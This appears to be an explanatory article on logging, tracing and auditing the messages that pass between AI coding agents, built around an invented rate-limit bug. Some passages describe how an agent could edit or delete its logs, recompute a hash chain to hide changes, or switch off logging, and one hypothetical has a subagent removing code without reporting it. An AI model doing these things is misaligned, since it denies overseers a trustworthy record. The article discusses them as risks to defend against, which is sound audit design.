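# Auditing the messages between agents in an orchestrated coding system

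## How coding agents in one system hand work to each other

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands such as a test suite. A programmer gives it a request in ordinary language, and it works step by step until it has changed the code. In two widely used products, Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, one agent can start others, called subagents, to do parts of a task. The lead agent, or orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Ordinary software around the models, called the harness, runs the tools, carries the messages and keeps the records.

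The agents brief each other and report back mostly in plain prose. The user normally reads only the request and the closing answer. If the finished code is wrong, the cause may be in the messages between agents. For example, one agent may have left out a condition when passing on an instruction, or treated another agent's guess as fact. Anyone auditing such a system has to decide which messages to keep, in what form, and who or what should read them. People who build these systems disagree about whether reading the messages helps.

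### Why a coding system uses more than one agent

One reason is speed. Agents that investigate different causes of a bug, or write independent components, can work at the same time.

The other reason for splitting work between agents is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Everything an agent reads goes into it, including search results, error traces and long test logs. Osmani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Swarms* that a single agent reworking authentication across three services gets maybe 60% of the way before details from early steps blur into later ones. The figure is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but companies that make coding agents give the same reason for splitting work. OpenAI uses "context pollution" for useful information buried under intermediate output, and "context rot" for the gradual loss of performance as less relevant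 detail fills the conversation.

A subagent has its own context window, so it can read a very long log and return one paragraph without the log entering the orchestrator's window. Anthropic recommends subagents for side tasks like this, for restricting what an agent may do (for example, giving a reviewer no editing tools), and for sending routine work to a cheaper model.

Splitting work among agents raises the bill, because every subagent makes its own model calls. OpenAI advises developers to keep a single agent where each step depends directly on the one before, or where several agents would compete to change the same thing. For Codex, it suggests starting with work that mostly involves reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can produce conflicts. A less visible drawback is that a subagent has to rediscover or guess whatever the orchestrator knows but doesn't pass on.

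### One request, five agents

In an invented example, a company runs a web service that its customers' programs call with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. A developer at the company asks the coding system to limit each API key to 100 requests a minute and keep the existing error format unchanged.

The orchestrator looks through the repository, finds where requests come in, and divides the work. It gives one subagent the limiter, another the tests, and another the documentation. The limiter subagent finds that the service runs on several servers, which need a shared place to keep their counts, so it starts a helper to write the storage. When the helper finishes, it reports to the limiter subagent. All three subagents report to the orchestrator, which combines the changes, runs the whole test suite, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to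 the main version of the code. A colleague of the developer reads the changed lines, then approves and merges them.

The requirement changes along this route. In its instructions to all three subagents, the orchestrator describes the limit as "per client". This is a natural paraphrase, since the company's clients are its customers and each customer has a key. The requirement about the error format is passed on word for word. The limiter subagent then asks its helper for a counter "per client". The helper has only that phrase to work from, so it interprets "client" as an IP address, the network address a request comes from, and counts requests by address.

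Nothing fails, because the test subagent's test can't distinguish a limiter that counts by address from one that counts by key. It sends 101 requests with one key from one machine and expects the service to refuse the last. The documentation gives the limit as 100 requests a minute per client. The orchestrator tells the developer that the limit is in place and that all tests pass.

After release, forty people in one office, who use their own keys behind one network address, find that they share an allowance of 100 requests a minute. Another customer, who calls the service from ten servers with one key, gets 1,000. The case is hard to audit because each message was defensible when read alone. The orchestrator loosened the wording, the limiter subagent repeated it, the helper chose an interpretation without asking, and the test subagent wrote a test that would pass under either reading.

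### The four routes by which information moves

Agents in such a system pass information to each other through delegation messages, reports, peer messages and shared state. A "hop" is one transfer of information from one agent to another by any of these routes. In the example, the phrase "per client" made two hops, from the orchestrator to the limiter subagent and then to the helper, before any agent wrote code from it.

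#### Delegation messages

A delegation message is the text one agent writes to give another its task. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context window. The harness fills it with the subagent's standing instructions and, usually, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's status, followed by the delegation message. The subagent does not receive the conversation with the user or the files the calling agent has already read. Even when a user picks a subagent by name, the main agent writes the delegation message, based on what the user said. Anthropic therefore tells users who ask for delegation to restate any rule that must reach a subagent that skips the project's instruction files.

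Instead of writing a brief, the main agent in Claude Code can start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far, including the user's own words. By default, the main agent can start forks without a request from the user. If the limiter subagent had started as a fork, it would have had "per API key" in its context. But forks cannot start further forks, so the helper one layer down would still have depended on what the limiter subagent wrote.

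OpenAI leaves a similar choice to the calling agent. Its guide to Multi-agent, a beta feature of the programming interface to its models, describes a `spawn_agent` call that creates a subagent and assigns its first task. In the instructions it adds for the lead agent, OpenAI explains that one of the call's parameters sets how much of the caller's context the subagent receives. So the same request can produce a subagent that has seen the user's wording in one run and only a paraphrase in another.

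Shi, who read the Codex source code, describes its subagents as a tree of named, recoverable threads. Codex registers each subagent, stores the link between parent and child, and only then sends the first input. Unlike a function that ends when it returns a value, a subagent remains available, so the parent can carry on with other work and write to it again later.

#### Reports

A report is the text a subagent returns when it stops work. The searches, failed attempts and command output stay in the subagent's own context window. This separation is intentional, but it means the caller knows the work mainly through the subagent's summary. The brief partly determines what that summary contains. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users to say what the subagent should return, such as specific findings or recommendations.

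When subagents are nested, reports pass through the same layers as instructions. In an interactive Claude Code session, a subagent waits for the background helpers it has started, and only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the main conversation. In the example, the helper might have reported that "requests are counted by IP address", but the orchestrator would have received this detail only if the limiter subagent had repeated it in its own summary.

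Claude Code also adds a header to each report that a subagent returns to its caller. The header identifies the report as a subagent's output and states that any instruction or claim of approval inside it does not carry the user's authority. Anthropic's stated reason is that a subagent may have read web pages or files that nobody reviewed, which can contain instructions aimed at the main conversation.

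#### Peer messages

A peer message goes from one subagent to another without passing through the orchestrator. In the example, the test subagent might ask the limiter subagent which error code the service returns for a refused request, and the orchestrator may have no record of the exchange.

Claude Code has the most developed form of this in its agent teams, which Anthropic labels experimental and leaves off by default. A team has a lead and several teammates, each a full Claude Code session with its own context window. Each agent's mailbox is a file on the user's disk, and any teammate can write to any other by name. Reaching the whole team requires a separate message to each recipient. The harness reports a message as sent only after writing it to the recipient's mailbox, and labels it for the recipient as coming from another session, not from the user. A teammate cannot approve an action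 on the user's behalf.

When agent teams appeared in Claude Code in February 2026, Osmani wrote that teammates could talk to each other, while subagents could only report to their parent. By November, however, an ordinary subagent with the messaging tool received a list at startup of the other named agents in the session and could message any of them, according to Anthropic. An auditor who assumes that subagents communicate only with their caller may therefore miss some of the traffic.

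Codex changed in a similar way. Willison (2026), in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, noted that subagents became generally available there on 16 March 2026 and found them very similar to Claude Code's. At that stage, subagents could communicate only with their parent. Vaughan (2026), in *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI*, describes the system that replaced this one over versions 0.118 to 0.120, in which each agent has a path as its address and agents can send each other structured messages.

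OpenAI's Multi-agent guide shows how such addresses work. The lead agent is `/root`. A reviewer that it starts is `/root/reviewer`, and a tester that the reviewer starts is `/root/reviewer/tester`, so the path also records who started whom. In the example, the storage helper might be `/root/limiter/storage`. Besides `spawn_agent`, the agents have two calls for passing on text, and these differ in effect:

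- `send_message` puts a message in another agent's queue without starting a new turn, a turn being one stretch of work. A message to an idle agent therefore waits until something else sets that agent to work.
- `followup_task` gives an existing subagent more to do and starts or resumes its turn.

Three other calls let an agent wait for updates, interrupt another agent, or list all agents with their status and the last task message each received. The developer's application receives a record of these calls, including the author and recipient of each message, but OpenAI encrypts the message text.

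#### Shared state

Agents can also pass information through shared state, which means files, Git branches, task lists and databases that more than one agent reads or changes. If the documentation subagent opens the limiter's source file to see what it should describe, it gets information from the agent that wrote the file without any message between them.

An agent team in Claude Code coordinates largely through a shared task list, provided the agents have the necessary tools. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. When a teammate completes a task, the harness unblocks the tasks that depended on it, and idle teammates pick up the next free one. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which holds up the tasks that depend on it. The list can therefore mislead the agents that rely on it.

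Code is the most important shared state, and products differ in how much they isolate the agents editing it. A Claude Code subagent can work in its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, so nobody else's unfinished edits appear in its files. Agent teams don't isolate teammates this way, so Anthropic advises users to give each teammate a different set of files. In OpenAI's Agents API, a service that runs whole agent sessions for developers, the coordinator and all subagents share one filesystem, and agents that edit the same files have to coordinate their changes themselves.

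Shared state can outlast the task. A Claude Code subagent can have a memory directory where it keeps notes for later conversations, and Anthropic recommends the version that a team can store in the repository with the code. A note that the service "limits requests per client" could mislead an agent that starts work a month later.

### How large the tree can grow

Each layer of subagents adds one handoff on the way down and another on the way up, so the default limits on the number of layers affect how many times an instruction may pass from agent to agent. These limits have changed several times during 2026, so advice from the spring is often out of date.

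| System | Layers of subagents | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | Three below the main conversation by default | 20 by default, with no limit on the total over a session |
| Claude Code agent teams, October 2026 | Teammates cannot start teammates | No hard limit; Anthropic suggests starting with 3 to 5 |
| Codex, June 2026 | One by default | 6 open threads by default |
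| Codex, September 2026 | No depth setting in the manual | Codex chooses, unless the user sets a limit |
| OpenAI Multi-agent, November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 active subagents by default |

The June settings come from OpenAI's *Subagents*, a manual page for Codex, which advised users to keep the single layer unless they specifically needed more. It warned that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, with higher cost and less predictable behaviour. By September OpenAI had dropped the depth setting from its list of options and renamed the setting for simultaneous threads. The Agents API has a different default of six simultaneous subagents, not counting the coordinator.

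The rate-limit example needs only two layers, which Claude Code's current defaults allow. Codex's June defaults would have stopped the limiter subagent from starting a helper. In a system without a fixed depth, a developer cannot know in advance how many agents will restate a requirement before one acts on it.

### Logging, monitoring and auditing

People often use these words for the same thing, but they name separate activities, and a system can have one without the others.

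Logging means keeping a record, whether or not anyone reads it. Claude Code writes each subagent's transcript to a separate file on the user's machine and deletes it after 30 days by default. Agent teams keep their mailboxes in a team directory, which the harness removes when the session ends, but the task list stays on disk.

Monitoring means reading messages or actions to flag or block some of them, usually while the work is still going on. The monitor can be a person, a simple program or another model. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier decides which actions may go ahead and reviews each message between agents before delivery. According to Anthropic, the recipient never gets a blocked message. It is far from clear that such a monitor would flag "per client", because the phrase is harmless and wrong only in comparison with what the user asked for.

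Auditing means reconstructing afterwards what happened and why. In the example, it starts when the office with forty keys complains. Someone finds the line that counts by IP address, identifies the agent that wrote it, looks up the instruction that agent received, and traces the wording back to where it departed from the request. This requires records from several agents, a way to link them, and knowledge of how the harness behaves, because a reader can infer more from a log entry than actually happened. For instance, when a teammate in an agent team has to plan before it edits, it sends the lead a request for approval, and Claude Code grants the request on arrival without the lead reviewing the plan. Someone who found that approval in a transcript could easily conclude that the lead had reviewed and agreed with the plan.

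### Four views of what to do about the messages

One view is that a system should record every message and link it to the step that caused it, so that a person can trace the IP-address limiter back to the orchestrator's paraphrase. Another is that agents should fill in set fields instead of writing free prose, with a field for what the limit applies to, so that a vague word is less likely to go unnoticed. Others would focus on the code, testing it with requests from one address under two keys, and would split tasks less often so that there are fewer messages to go wrong. A fourth view is that messages between agents can stay unreadable to users, who would judge the system by its actions and results.

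## The case for recording every message

In the rate-limit example, suppose the developer has found the line that counts requests by IP address and knows that the storage helper wrote it. The limiter subagent may have asked for a counter "per client" and left the helper to guess what a client was, or it may have asked for a counter "per API key" and the helper got it wrong. The code and the test results could be identical in both cases. So could the helper's report, since "requests are counted by IP address" is true either way.

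When a helper agent gets a task wrong, the remedy depends on whether its instruction was clear. If the instruction was vague, the developer should change how the agents brief each other, perhaps by having them copy the user's requirements word for word. If it was clear, the helper is at fault and may need a stronger model or a check on its work. Without the delegation message, nobody can tell which problem occurred, and a wrong guess leaves the real cause in place for the next task.

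It is also hard to know in advance which message will matter. "Per client" looked harmless when the orchestrator wrote it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that if a system doesn't log evidence while it is running, later analysis cannot faithfully recover it. Rerunning the task is a poor substitute because the orchestrator may word its instructions differently.

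According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but security staff still have to work out why Codex did it and what the user wanted. So when an alert fires at OpenAI, a separate AI agent reads the Codex logs, including the original request and the approval decisions, and gives its analysis to the security team.

### How a trace links the steps

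A chronological list of messages is hard to use when several agents work at once, because their entries are mixed together. Engineers who run large web services had the same problem, since one click can trigger calls to dozens of programs, and they dealt with it by tracing. A trace is the linked record of everything done for one task. It consists of spans, which are timed steps such as a model call or a subagent's entire run. Each span includes the trace's ID, its own ID and the ID of its parent, the step that caused it.

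A shortened trace of the rate-limit task might look like this:

```
a1  orchestrator works on the request
├── a2  call: start the limiter subagent            parent a1
│   └── b1  limiter subagent works                  parent a2
│       ├── b2  reads the request-handling code     parent b1
│       └── b3  call: start the storage helper      parent b1
│           └── c1  storage helper works            parent b3
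│               └── c2  writes the counter          parent c1
├── a3  call: start the test subagent               parent a1
└── a4  call: start the documentation subagent      parent a1
```

An auditor can start at the faulty code, c2, and follow the parent links upwards. The delegation messages at b3 and a2 both contain "per client", but the user's request at a1 contains "API key". So the wording changed when the orchestrator briefed the limiter subagent.

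How useful a parent link is depends on what it points to. According to Anthropic, Claude Code nests a subagent's spans under the tool call that started it, as in the sketch above, so the link identifies the specific delegation. fengsxy's *Span Schema*, a trace format for the OpenClaw agent, instead links a subagent's session to the calling agent's whole session. If that agent has started three subagents, the parent link alone won't show which call started which subagent.

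A trace can also break where work passes from one program to another. If the second program doesn't receive the trace ID, it will begin a new trace with no link to the original trace. When a developer's program starts Claude Code, Anthropic's software development kit passes the ID to Claude Code automatically.

Peer messages fit this tree less well. If the limiter subagent sends the test subagent the error code to expect, the message affects the test, but the limiter subagent is not the test subagent's parent. Tracing formats can usually record this with an extra link between two spans in different branches. The harness has to add that link, and if it doesn't, the tree will look complete but won't show where the test got the error code.

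### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for traces, logs and measurements, so that one tool can analyze records from different programs. It also publishes "semantic conventions", agreed names for spans and their attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a `create_agent` span, mainly for agents on remote services, and an `invoke_agent` span for running an agent. It requires some attributes more strictly than others.

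| Level | Attributes of an `invoke_agent` span |
|---|---|
| Required | Name of the operation, name of the model provider |
| Required if available or applicable | The agent's ID, name, version and description; conversation ID; model requested |
| Recommended | Exact model that responded; number of tokens (units of text) read and written |
| Opt-in | Messages given to the model |

A system can therefore follow the conventions fully and still export a trace that contains none of the text of the agents' messages. For the rate-limit task, such a trace would include the times, agent names and token counts but omit the phrase "per client".

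The conventions are also better suited to describing one agent's call to another than a conversation between agents. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, from a small open-source project, lists communication and delegation between agents among the conventions' gaps and proposes a separate group of `handoff` attributes to cover them.

OpenTelemetry's agent conventions may still change, since their status is "Development". OpenTelemetry (2026) set up a separate repository for the generative AI conventions in May, and in June it deprecated the old definitions in its main repository, as Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* notes. The new repository had no official release by 21 August, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry.

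In October, the Chinese-language post *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) still described OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions as unstable. The conventions for single model calls were fairly mature, but those for several agents working together were still taking shape. Fngi warns that when an update renames an attribute, a dashboard that filters on the old name may lose data without showing an error. An auditor's search for delegation messages could miss some in the same way.

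### Why the text is usually missing

OpenTelemetry made recording the text optional for privacy and performance reasons. An earlier version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any tool that captured prompts to let users turn this off, partly because people may type personal information into them. Another early version, hosted by CNCFStack, adds that context windows can be extremely large and that sending so much data to a logging service may slow the application down.

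The privacy concern is serious for coding agents. The test subagent in the example needs a working API key to send its 101 requests. If the orchestrator puts that key in the delegation message, somebody could also steal it from a log of every message. But AgentLeak, a study described by Wang and colleagues, found that sensitive data can travel through messages between agents even when the final output contains none of it. A company that keeps no record of those messages can't easily find such leaks.

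The harness could remove secrets before writing the record, replacing each key with a fixed placeholder such as `KEY_1`. An auditor could then tell that two messages mention the same key without seeing it. Automatic redaction will miss some secrets, so the company also has to limit who can read the log and how long the log is kept.

The products leave most of this switched off. Tracing in Anthropic's Claude Code is still in beta and off by default. Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, says that even when a user turns telemetry on, it redacts prompts and tool inputs unless the user changes two more settings. The delegation message is an input to the tool that starts a subagent, so a user who wants to export it will probably need the setting for tool inputs.

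The model's replies are absent from the traces, according to the monitoring company Fiddler. Claude Code exports them as log events instead, so an auditor would have to join the two sets of records. Claude Code's local transcripts do contain the text, but their 30-day retention period may end before the office with forty keys complains.

In October, Anthropic gave developers who build their own agents on its models a similar option by adding trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). OpenAI lets Codex users export events such as user prompts, approval decisions and tool results, with a setting for logging prompts. OpenAI's examples of exported events don't include messages between agents, and where OpenAI encrypts those messages, users who log them still can't read them.

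These defaults make sense for a company worried about leaks, but they make failures harder to investigate. People tend to turn on detailed logging after something has gone wrong, and by then the message they need is gone.

### Instrumenting the agents or intercepting the traffic

Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging methods by where, what and how they log. "Where" can mean the whole run, individual calls to models and tools, or communication between agents and other components. "What" covers the agents' identities and state, the inputs and results of each step, measurements such as time and cost, any reasoning the agents write out, and the permissions they act under.

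Most of the methods record local activity in some detail, but they record what passes between agents less consistently, and fewer keep reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues point out that a log of an exchange between two agents must preserve who the participants were and how they were related, as well as what each one did. In the rate-limit example, full transcripts of the limiter subagent and the helper would be of limited use without a record that one had briefed the other.

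A developer can record messages by instrumenting the agents, which means adding code to the harness or framework to report each step as it happens, or by intercepting traffic at a boundary the agents have to cross, such as a gateway between them and their tools. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey, works from outside the application. It monitors encrypted connections at the point where the text is still readable, along with the operating system's record of what programs do.

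Instrumentation has better access to context. It can use the harness's data to identify a piece of text as a delegation message from the limiter subagent to the helper. But each framework needs its own instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says engineers have to find places in the framework to attach the code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result, and keep it working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code.

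Interception depends less on the framework and can catch activity that the harness fails to report, but it makes messages harder to attribute to a particular agent. In the example, several agents on one machine may call the same model provider at the same moment, and a program watching the network has to work out which agent made each call. The program may also be unable to distinguish a delegation message from the rest of the prompt.

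The two methods record a message at different points. Instrumentation in the harness can record the text the limiter subagent sent, while interception at the connection to the model can record the whole prompt the helper's model received, after any additions or cuts by the harness. An auditor would want both, but Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine the two.

### AgentTrace, a design for instrumentation

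*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) gives one of the more complete designs for logging from inside the agent. AgentTrace is a Python package that wraps an agent's public methods, the operations that other code can call. When something calls a method, the wrapper logs a start event with a summary of the inputs, then runs the method. Afterwards it logs either a completion event, with the duration and a summary of the result, or an error.

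The records fall into three groups, which AlSayyad and colleagues call surfaces. The operational surface holds these method calls. The cognitive surface holds prompts, the model's replies, and any plans or reasoning in those replies. The contextual surface holds interactions with outside systems, such as web services, databases and files. All records share an "envelope" of fields: a unique ID, the surface, the trace and span IDs, the exact time, and a body whose structure depends on the surface. The package checks each record against the schema as it writes it. It appends operational and cognitive records to a local file and can also export them to OpenTelemetry. Most contextual records go to OpenTelemetry.

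AlSayyad and colleagues show how somebody might build such a record, but they report no experiment. They describe the overhead as minimal, but this is a design goal. They report no measurements of how much AgentTrace slows an agent down, how many events it misses, or whether its logs help anyone find a fault.

The design also has gaps for auditing messages. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, AgentTrace covers whole runs and single calls, but not communication between agents. It stores method inputs as summaries, and a summary of a delegation message could omit an important word, although the receiving model's prompt might preserve it. A logging failure never stops the agent, so work can continue unrecorded. That is sensible for a debugging tool, but a company that needs a dependable audit trail might prefer a harness that delivers only messages it can record, even though a logging fault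 would then halt the work.

The cognitive surface raises a more general objection, which is that a model can write one reason in the log while something else determines what it does. If the helper wrote "a client is a machine that connects to the service", that would plausibly explain its choice but not prove why it made it. Sometimes there is no written reasoning. Wang and colleagues discuss a system called Watson that reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but they caution that the result is an inference and further from the evidence than anything the agent itself wrote.

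This limits what a record can establish about motives more than what it can establish about messages. The developer can correct the "per client" error without knowing why the helper chose IP addresses. They only need to know that the helper never received the words "API key", which a good record can show.

### A record of one hop

The record below covers the hop from the limiter subagent to the helper (span b3 in the trace). Its format and values are invented, but its fields draw on the designs above. The shortened strings of letters and digits stand for hashes.

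```
record:            412
trace / span:      7c1e / b3
parent span:       b1
sender:            /root/limiter
receiver:          /root/limiter/storage
sender model:      example-large-2026-10-02
receiver model:    example-small-2026-09-15
time sent:         2026-12-01 10:14:07.212 UTC
time received:     2026-12-01 10:14:07.930 UTC
text as sent:      "Write shared storage for the rate limiter.
                   Keep one counter per client and reset it
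                   every minute. Return the function names."
text as received:  "Task from another agent, not from the user.
                   Write shared storage for the rate limiter.
                   Keep one counter per client and reset it
                   every minute. Return the function names."
also in context:   standing instructions      51d0...
                   project instruction file   e7a9...
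                   repository status          0b36...
previous hash:     a83f...
this hash:         d214...
```

The trace and span IDs show where the message belongs in the task, and the parent span identifies the work that produced it. The sender and receiver fields hold addresses in the style of OpenAI's Multi-agent feature. The record number makes it possible to detect missing records, such as 412 when the log jumps from 411 to 413.

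Recording the text both as sent and as received helps distinguish an agent's mistake from a change made by the harness. The sent copy shows what the limiter subagent asked for. The received copy shows what the helper had to work with after the harness had added a header, shortened a long message or, in some systems, blocked it altogether. If the sender had written "per API key" and the received copy broke off before those words, the fault would lie with the harness, not with either agent. It is also useful to record the times the message was sent and received, because a message can wait in a queue and an agent can't have acted on an instruction before it arrived.

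The model fields should record exact versions. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a program requests and the model that responds, because a request for a general name can be answered by a particular dated version. If the same brief produces the right counter one week and the wrong one the next, the developer will want to know whether the model changed.

A simple message log would leave out the field for the rest of the helper's context. "Per client" would have been clear enough if the helper had also had the user's request, but the three other items this record lists in its context window don't include the request. An auditor should still open the project instruction file, since a line such as "we call each API key a client" would shift the blame back to the helper. For a subagent that has been working for some time, the list would also have to include the files and command output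 it has read.

#### Keeping the volume down

This field also accounts for most of the log's volume. The rate-limit task has only four delegation messages and four reports, perhaps a few pages of text. Prompts are much larger, because a model usually receives the conversation so far each time the harness calls it. OpenTelemetry defines its attribute for input messages as the chat history provided to the model, so a log that fills in this attribute at every call stores the early messages repeatedly. If an agent makes 50 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to its context, the last prompt contains 100,000 tokens, but the 50 prompts together contain 2,550,000.

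Most of that is repetition. The harness can store each piece of text once and refer to it by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. The sample record uses hashes this way for the three items in the helper's context. The log for this agent would then need about 100,000 tokens of text plus the references.

Cutting long entries short is riskier. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Agent Tracing, with Truncation Limits and Uneven Payload Defaults* (2026) describes a tracing service that does this. If a logging service cut the requirement about the error format from the end of the orchestrator's brief, an auditor might conclude that the orchestrator had left it out. A log that shortens text should at least mark the cut and give the original length.

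Wang and colleagues propose finding the smallest set of evidence that each kind of analysis needs, which could save a lot of storage. They also propose recording in more detail when an agent behaves suspiciously, but this would not have helped with a phrase as harmless-looking as "per client".

#### Making changes visible

An agent that can run commands may be able to edit the log. AgentTrace opens its local files so that it can only add to the end, but this doesn't stop another program on the same machine from changing them. An agent can also change transcripts on a developer's computer if it runs under the developer's account and nothing else restricts where it can write. Even an agent with no intent to deceive could delete records with a careless command to clean up old files.

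The last two fields make such changes visible. A good hash function gives a completely different result if even one character of its input changes, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. Each record's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the record before it:

hash of record *n* = H(contents of record *n* + hash of record *n* − 1)

If someone later changes "per client" to "per API key" in record 412, the record's contents no longer match its hash. If they calculate a new hash for record 412, it no longer matches the "previous hash" in record 413. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash in every later record.

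If each record in the log includes a hash of the one before it, an agent with full control of the file could still alter a record and recompute every later hash. It could also delete the last hundred records, which leaves a shorter chain with no visible break. The harness therefore has to send the latest hash, or better the records themselves, to a separate machine where the agents can't write. When several agents work at once, one program also has to put the records in order. The chain only protects a record after it is written and can't show that the record was true, which is a good reason to have the harness write the log and not the agents.

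An agent that could turn off logging wouldn't need to forge anything. Fiddler's documentation for Claude Code suggests that Anthropic has considered this. A project's settings files, which an agent may be able to edit, can stop some content from being recorded, but they cannot override settings that a company manages centrally. A company that relies on the log should use the central settings.

Linked hashes conflict with the need to delete personal data, because removing a message breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the text in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the text, and the rest of the log can still be verified. The company should mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise anyone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the log.

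### Files need records too

A complete log of messages would still miss whatever agents learn from each other's files. Suppose the documentation subagent works from the limiter's source file, and the published documentation mentions a response header that the service never sends. No message contains the mistake, and the final version of the source file doesn't contain it either. Two further records would explain it:

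```
10:21:40  read   limiter.py  version 3f9a          documentation subagent
10:23:05  write  limiter.py  version 3f9a -> c77b  limiter subagent
```

The documentation subagent read version 3f9a, and the limiter subagent replaced it with c77b less than 90 seconds later. If the header was in 3f9a and is missing from c77b, the documentation was accurate when written, and the limiter subagent removed the header without reporting it.

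Git's history alone often can't show which version of a file an agent read. Git stores only committed versions and doesn't record who read them, while agents that share a working directory can read each other's files between commits. The harness therefore has to record a hash of the file's contents at each read and write, and keep a copy of each version. Shared task lists need similar records, because an auditor may need to know who marked a task as completed and which agents acted on it.

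AgentTrace is meant to cover files, among other outside systems, but its automatic capture works by altering common Python libraries for web requests, databases and caches. A coding agent often changes files by running shell commands, which don't go through those libraries. AgentSight watches the operating system, which can catch such changes, but somebody then has to match each one to the agent that caused it.

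Memory directories make messages harder to trace because an agent may read a note long after it was written. If the note is a month old, the read appears in a newer trace than the write. A hash of the note can connect the two if the company keeps the old log for as long as the note is in use.

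## The case for fixed message formats

A log can show that the storage helper never received the words "API key", but the developer reads it only after the office with forty keys has complained. A fixed format could reveal the omission before the helper starts work. It replaces the prose brief with a message schema, a fixed set of typed fields that every message must fill. An ordinary program called a validator checks each message against the schema, and the harness delivers only the messages that pass.

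Omissions are hard to see in prose. "Keep one counter per client and reset it every minute" reads like a complete instruction, with no sign that the user asked for something more exact. If the message format has a field for the user's own requirements and the limiter subagent leaves it empty, anyone can see the gap, and a program can detect it without any logic specific to rate limits. This check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time.

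### Agent languages of the 1990s

Researchers tried fixed message formats for agents long before language models. Around 1990, the Knowledge Sharing Effort began work on ways for programs with different internal designs to exchange knowledge. One result was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Every KQML message opens with a "performative", which names the kind of speech act, such as asking or telling, and has a separate field for the content. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), later developed FIPA ACL, which has the same syntax but different names for some message types. FIPA (2002) made its message structure a standard in December of that year.

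In this syntax, the limiter subagent's brief might look like this:

```
(request
  :sender    limiter
  :receiver  storage-helper
  :content   "Keep one counter per client"
  :language  English
  :ontology  api-service-terms)
```

Because the speech act is separate from the content, software can deliver a request or match an answer to its question without understanding the content. Labrou and Finin report in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* that KQML software ignored the content except to find where it ended. The message above would therefore pass. The `ontology` field, which names the vocabulary the content uses, might have helped if somebody had written a vocabulary that defined "client" and the helper had looked the word up.

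FIPA's designers also tried to define what sending a message commits an agent to. An agent should `inform` another of something only if it believes the statement, doesn't think the other already knows whether it is true, and intends the other to believe it. An outside program can't easily check these beliefs and intentions. Labrou and Finin found that using KQML or FIPA ACL had in practice come to mean parsing and queuing messages correctly, while each application decided what the messages meant. Messages between coding agents should be easier to check, because much of a brief refers to things the harness can look up, such as the user's request and the files in the repository.

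Some current designs still separate a message's type from its content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a schema with performatives such as "inform", "request" and "reject", a content field in natural language, and optional structured data. A schema like this helps with routing, but a phrase such as "per client" would go in the content field, the only one the software doesn't check.

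### Documents and questions in 2023

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, structured the message content itself. Their system imitates a software company. A product manager agent writes a requirements document, and an architect turns it into lists of files, data structures and interface definitions. A project manager then assigns tasks to engineers, and a fifth role writes tests. Each role has its own schema for its output. The agents publish their documents to a shared pool, subscribe to the ones their role needs, and start work only when everything they depend on has arrived.

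For seven software tasks, human raters scored how well the resulting programs ran, using a scale from 1 to 4. MetaGPT averaged 3.75, while ChatDev, a rival system whose agents hold conversations, averaged 2.25. MetaGPT's programs also needed fewer manual corrections, averaging 0.83 compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's.

Hong and colleagues never ran the same roles with prose in place of documents, so their results don't show whether the document format caused this. Their ablations, which are runs with one component removed, tested other parts of the system. On two tasks, an engineer agent alone scored 1.0 for executability and a team of four roles scored 4.0. Letting the engineer run its code and fix the errors raised pass rates by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points on two sets of short programming problems. This step also explains most of the difference in corrections, since MetaGPT needed 2.25 without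 it.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) handles missing information differently. Its agents work in pairs, with an instructor that sets a subtask and an assistant that carries it out. Before giving its solution, the assistant asks the instructor for specific details it lacks, such as the exact name of an external library, and waits for the reply.

Qian and colleagues tested the step of asking for details by removing it. The share of programs without placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%, and the overall quality score fell from 0.3953 to 0.3094. That score combines completeness, whether the program runs, and how closely the code resembles the request in meaning. Removing the agents' role descriptions lowered the score more, to 0.2212. Asking for details therefore helped, at least with the GPT-3.5 model they used. But a broad measure of resemblance probably wouldn't distinguish a limiter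 that counts by key from one that counts by address.

Qian and colleagues also compared the two systems and got the opposite ranking, with ChatDev at 0.3953 and MetaGPT at 0.1523. Each group's system won on that group's own tasks and measures, so these results don't show whether documents or conversations work better. A system can also combine the two, because a form can include a field for questions.

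### A form for the rate-limit task

The form below is an invented replacement for the limiter subagent's brief to the storage helper.

```
from / to:  /root/limiter -> /root/limiter/storage

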